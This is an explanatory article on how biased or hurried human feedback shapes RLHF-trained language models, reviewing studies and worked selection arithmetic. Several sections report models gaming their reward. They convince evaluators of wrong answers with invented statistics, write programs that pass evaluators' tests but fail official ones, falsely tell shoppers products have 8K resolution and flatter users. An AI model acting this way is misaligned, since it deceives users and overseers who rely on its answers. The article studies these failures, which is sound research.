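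Preferences showed a similar pattern. When separate groups rated the replies for overall quality and for assertiveness, the two ratings correlated at 0.68. This doesn't show that an assertive tone caused the higher scores, since people may also perceive a good reply as more assertive. The instruction to sound cautious also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. In an earlier experiment, refusals lowered quality scores more than any other error did, and much more than factual errors did. A reward model trained on such scores would therefore learn to penalise refusals much more heavily than false statements.

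### Three minutes to judge an answer

Wen and colleagues tested what happens when a language model trains on a reward with weaknesses like these. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program.

They then hired people to judge answers that the model gave before and after RLHF to 250 questions from each task. For the passages, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. For the programs, 10 students with experience in Python had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions, and nobody saw the same question twice.

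The correct answers to the questions about passages came from three to five people who had read the passages without a time limit. On this task, the evaluators' error therefore measures how far their quick judgments differ from other people's slow ones. For the programs, the standard was a set of about 34 tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' accuracy before | After | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
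|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, human judgments of similar arguments | 57.1% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 59.2% | 51.8% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 68.7% | 54.3% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns show false-positive rates, the share of wrong answers that evaluators judged correct. RLHF barely improved the model's accuracy, but evaluators approved its answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often.

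Evaluators accepted fewer than half of the model's wrong answers before it was trained and well over half of its wrong answers about passages afterward. Noise alone could explain the first rate but not the second, and a majority vote would tend to make the later errors more common.

Evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF even though they tried at least as hard. They used their full three minutes on the passages both before and after. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. Most evaluators did worse after the model was trained, between 71% and 90% depending on the setting.

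The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it supported a false claim about academic publishing with made-up statistics, which the evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. Its wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluator wrote, whereas the original model's programs often failed the first one. One of the trained model's wrong programs passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

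Wen and colleagues didn't give anyone extra time with the same answers, so their study doesn't show how many of these mistakes another half hour would correct. Lack of time was also only part of the problem, because the judgments used to train the first reward model came from people with no time limit, and training a language model with it still made wrong answers more convincing.

### A dispute about the training

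Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training caused much of this result. They found that the experiment's code cut off the passages so early that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model didn't receive the passages at all. So the language model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, but a persuasive argument could still earn a high score.

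They repeated the training with the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, but gave both models the whole passage, used a newer language model, and let it reason before answering. The language model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they left out text again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

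Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and didn't run the human evaluation again. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Wen and colleagues told them that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators have limited information too. But the original paper doesn't mention this choice, and few developers would deliberately train a model on questions it can't answer.

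The figures in the table are still good evidence that people given three minutes to judge an answer often accept a convincing wrong one, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF makes a model produce more such answers.

The repeat is also some of the best evidence for the noise view. Anonymous visitors cast the Chatbot Arena votes, mostly on replies about other subjects, yet training on those votes moved the model towards the answers patient readers had given.

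### Where quick votes work

Quick votes seem to work best when one reply is clearly better. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers saw a reply to the wrong prompt beside a reply to the right one, and they rated the wrong one lower more than 97% of the time. In *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025), members of the public compared moving-dot animations made by different language models. On a sample of 150 comparisons, they agreed with two experts between 84.3% and 88.7% of the time. The public preferred OpenAI's o3 to Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, in 61.8% of comparisons, and the experts did so in 63.2% and 64.7%. However, the experts followed the same procedure as the public, so the study compares the public with experts, not quick judgments with considered ones. More thought may also add little to a judgment of which animation looks more natural.

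Factual accuracy is hard to judge at a glance. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 conversations whose users had already chosen the replies they preferred. Only 12 of the replies it examined contained factual claims, but nine of those had at least one error, usually a plausible one such as a slightly wrong number. The user had picked the option with the most mistakes in two cases, far too few to estimate how often this happens. The sample also suggests that most everyday requests are for recommendations or advice, where a quick preference may be closer to what the user would say later.

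Biased labels can still produce useful models. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that rewarding a model only for writing longer replies reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF in its experiments. The reward models had learned from the human comparisons to score longer replies higher. Raters may have preferred longer replies because they contained more information, which the raters might still value after an hour's thought, or because length looked like effort. Hosking and colleagues found that people preferred longer replies only up to the point where they became repetitive.

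Expert ratings aren't always a reliable standard either. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) asked pairs of experts to rate chatbots' emotional support on three qualities. Their agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.80 on how much a reply soothed the user but only 0.40 on how much it endorsed the user. When experts disagree this much, a gap between one expert's rating and a quick vote is weak evidence that the vote is biased.

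### Feedback before the outcome is known

A rater can also be wrong because they don't have the relevant facts yet. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated customers who asked a chatbot which of three products to buy. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer couldn't. A customer's utility was 0 if they bought nothing, −1 if they bought a product without the required feature, and up to 1, depending on the price, if they bought one with it.

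One version of the chatbot learned from ratings that customers gave before finding out whether the product met their needs. During training, satisfaction rose but true utility fell below zero, meaning customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Another version learned from ratings that customers gave after seeing the outcome, and both satisfaction and utility rose.

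Thinking for longer in the shop wouldn't have helped these customers, since only the chatbot knew the facts. To make a considered judgment, they would have needed to see the product's specifications or take it home. Liang and colleagues used a language model to play the customers during training, so the experiment shows how training can exploit a gap between early and late feedback, but it doesn't measure how large that gap is for people. They report that the chatbot trained with hindsight also did better in an online study with real participants.

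### Inconsistent and distressed raters

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters to test whether they only added noise. The majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters who only added noise to a large dataset would have changed the average label little, so the inconsistent raters leaned in a particular direction.

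This doesn't show that the remaining labels are closer to considered judgments, because consistent raters may also hold different values. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. They worry more about judgments of harm, political neutrality and emotional support, where a rater may form an opinion only because someone asked for one.

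Working conditions might create a shared bias too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under prolonged stress, perhaps from reading about violence or abuse, come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort. They call a lasting change of this kind a rater state shift. If a fraction f of comparisons come from raters in this state, and it makes them more likely by δ to choose the comforting reply, the average preference for that reply rises by

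f × δ

In one of their illustrations, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, so the average rises by 3 points. More labels from the same workforce won't remove this shift, even if the raters work independently. If they work in groups of 200 and their answers within a group correlate at 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. This correlation leaves the shift at 3 points but makes it harder to measure.

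All these numbers are hypothetical. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a method for testing it, but no measurements of raters or models. Most of the evidence they cite for psychological strain comes from content moderators, who do a related job, and they say there is little direct evidence about people who compare replies.

The proposed audit would give each model 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and borderline safety cases such as mentions of suicide. It would collect at least five replies to each prompt and measure features such as how early a reply validates the user's feelings and how often replies suggest outside help. If the hypothesis is right, models trained on the affected labels should offer unusually strong and early validation when a user is distressed, but not when the user asks a factual question.

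A planned pilot would apply the audit to three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model. The pilot can test whether the measures are reliable, but it can't show that raters' distress caused a difference between the stages, especially because GPT-4o, another language model, rated the newly generated comparisons used in training. The most direct test would check whether individual raters' preferences change as they see more distressing material, but AI companies keep the necessary records private.

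Even with those records, a developer would have to choose whose considered judgment to use as the standard, because a distressed rater might still prefer the comforting reply after an hour's thought.

### Choosing the best of sixteen

The difference between noise and bias matters more when a developer uses the labels to optimise a language model. With enough comparisons, a reward model averages out the noise but learns the bias that labellers share, and the developer then selects replies that score higher because of that bias.

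Suppose the reward model gives each reply a score of Q + B, where Q is the reply's true quality, as people would judge it after long thought, and B is the extra credit it gets from the quick raters' shared bias. Q and B are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The developer generates 16 replies and keeps the one with the highest score.

The scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning reply scores on average 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5 units, above the mean. Q and B vary equally, so each contributes half of this, and the reply is really only about 1.25 units better than average.

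| Replies to choose from | Apparent gain | True gain | True gain without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The last column shows the result when the labels contain only noise and the reward model has averaged it out. In this example, bias makes selection less effective, but true quality still rises. A developer who checked the selected outputs with more quick raters would measure the apparent gain, because those raters share the bias.

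Choosing the highest-rated reply can lower true quality if bias and quality are negatively correlated. For example, a confident tone might raise a reply's rating but leave less room for the caveats that make it accurate. If the bias B has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with true quality Q, the highest-rated of 16 replies has a rating about 2.8 units above average, but its true quality is about 0.2 units below average.

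Rare but very large biases can also do harm. Suppose that one reply in 100 contains an invented quotation so convincing that it adds 10 units to the score, and that there is no other bias. With 16 replies to choose from, usually none contains an invented quotation, and the true gain averages about 1.5. With 100 replies, there is a 63% chance that at least one does, and then such a reply is virtually always chosen. The average true gain drops to about 1.1, so choosing from more replies makes the result worse.

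RLHF changes how likely the language model is to write each reply, but it can amplify a bias in the same way. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, a shift in preference from 50% to 53% raises the comforting reply's score by about 0.12 relative to the alternative. For an ideally trained model, this multiplies the odds of producing the comforting reply instead of the other by

exp(0.12/λ)

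where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3. A weaker penalty makes the effect larger. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also cite simulations by Gao and colleagues in which a model's learned reward kept rising after its score from a larger, more trusted reward model had begun to fall.

Some of the bias in a trained model doesn't come from raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's preferences with those of reward models and of language models acting as judges. The language models showed a skew of roughly 75% to 85% towards sycophantic replies, compared with about 50% for people. A developer whose chatbot flatters users should check the reward model against the original human labels before blaming the raters.

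Developers who rely on slow judgments collected before training may also underestimate the bias afterwards, because training changes the replies that raters see. In Wen and colleagues' first setting, the false-positive rate was 41% before RLHF and 65% after. Developers should therefore collect new paired labels on the latest model's replies after each round of training.
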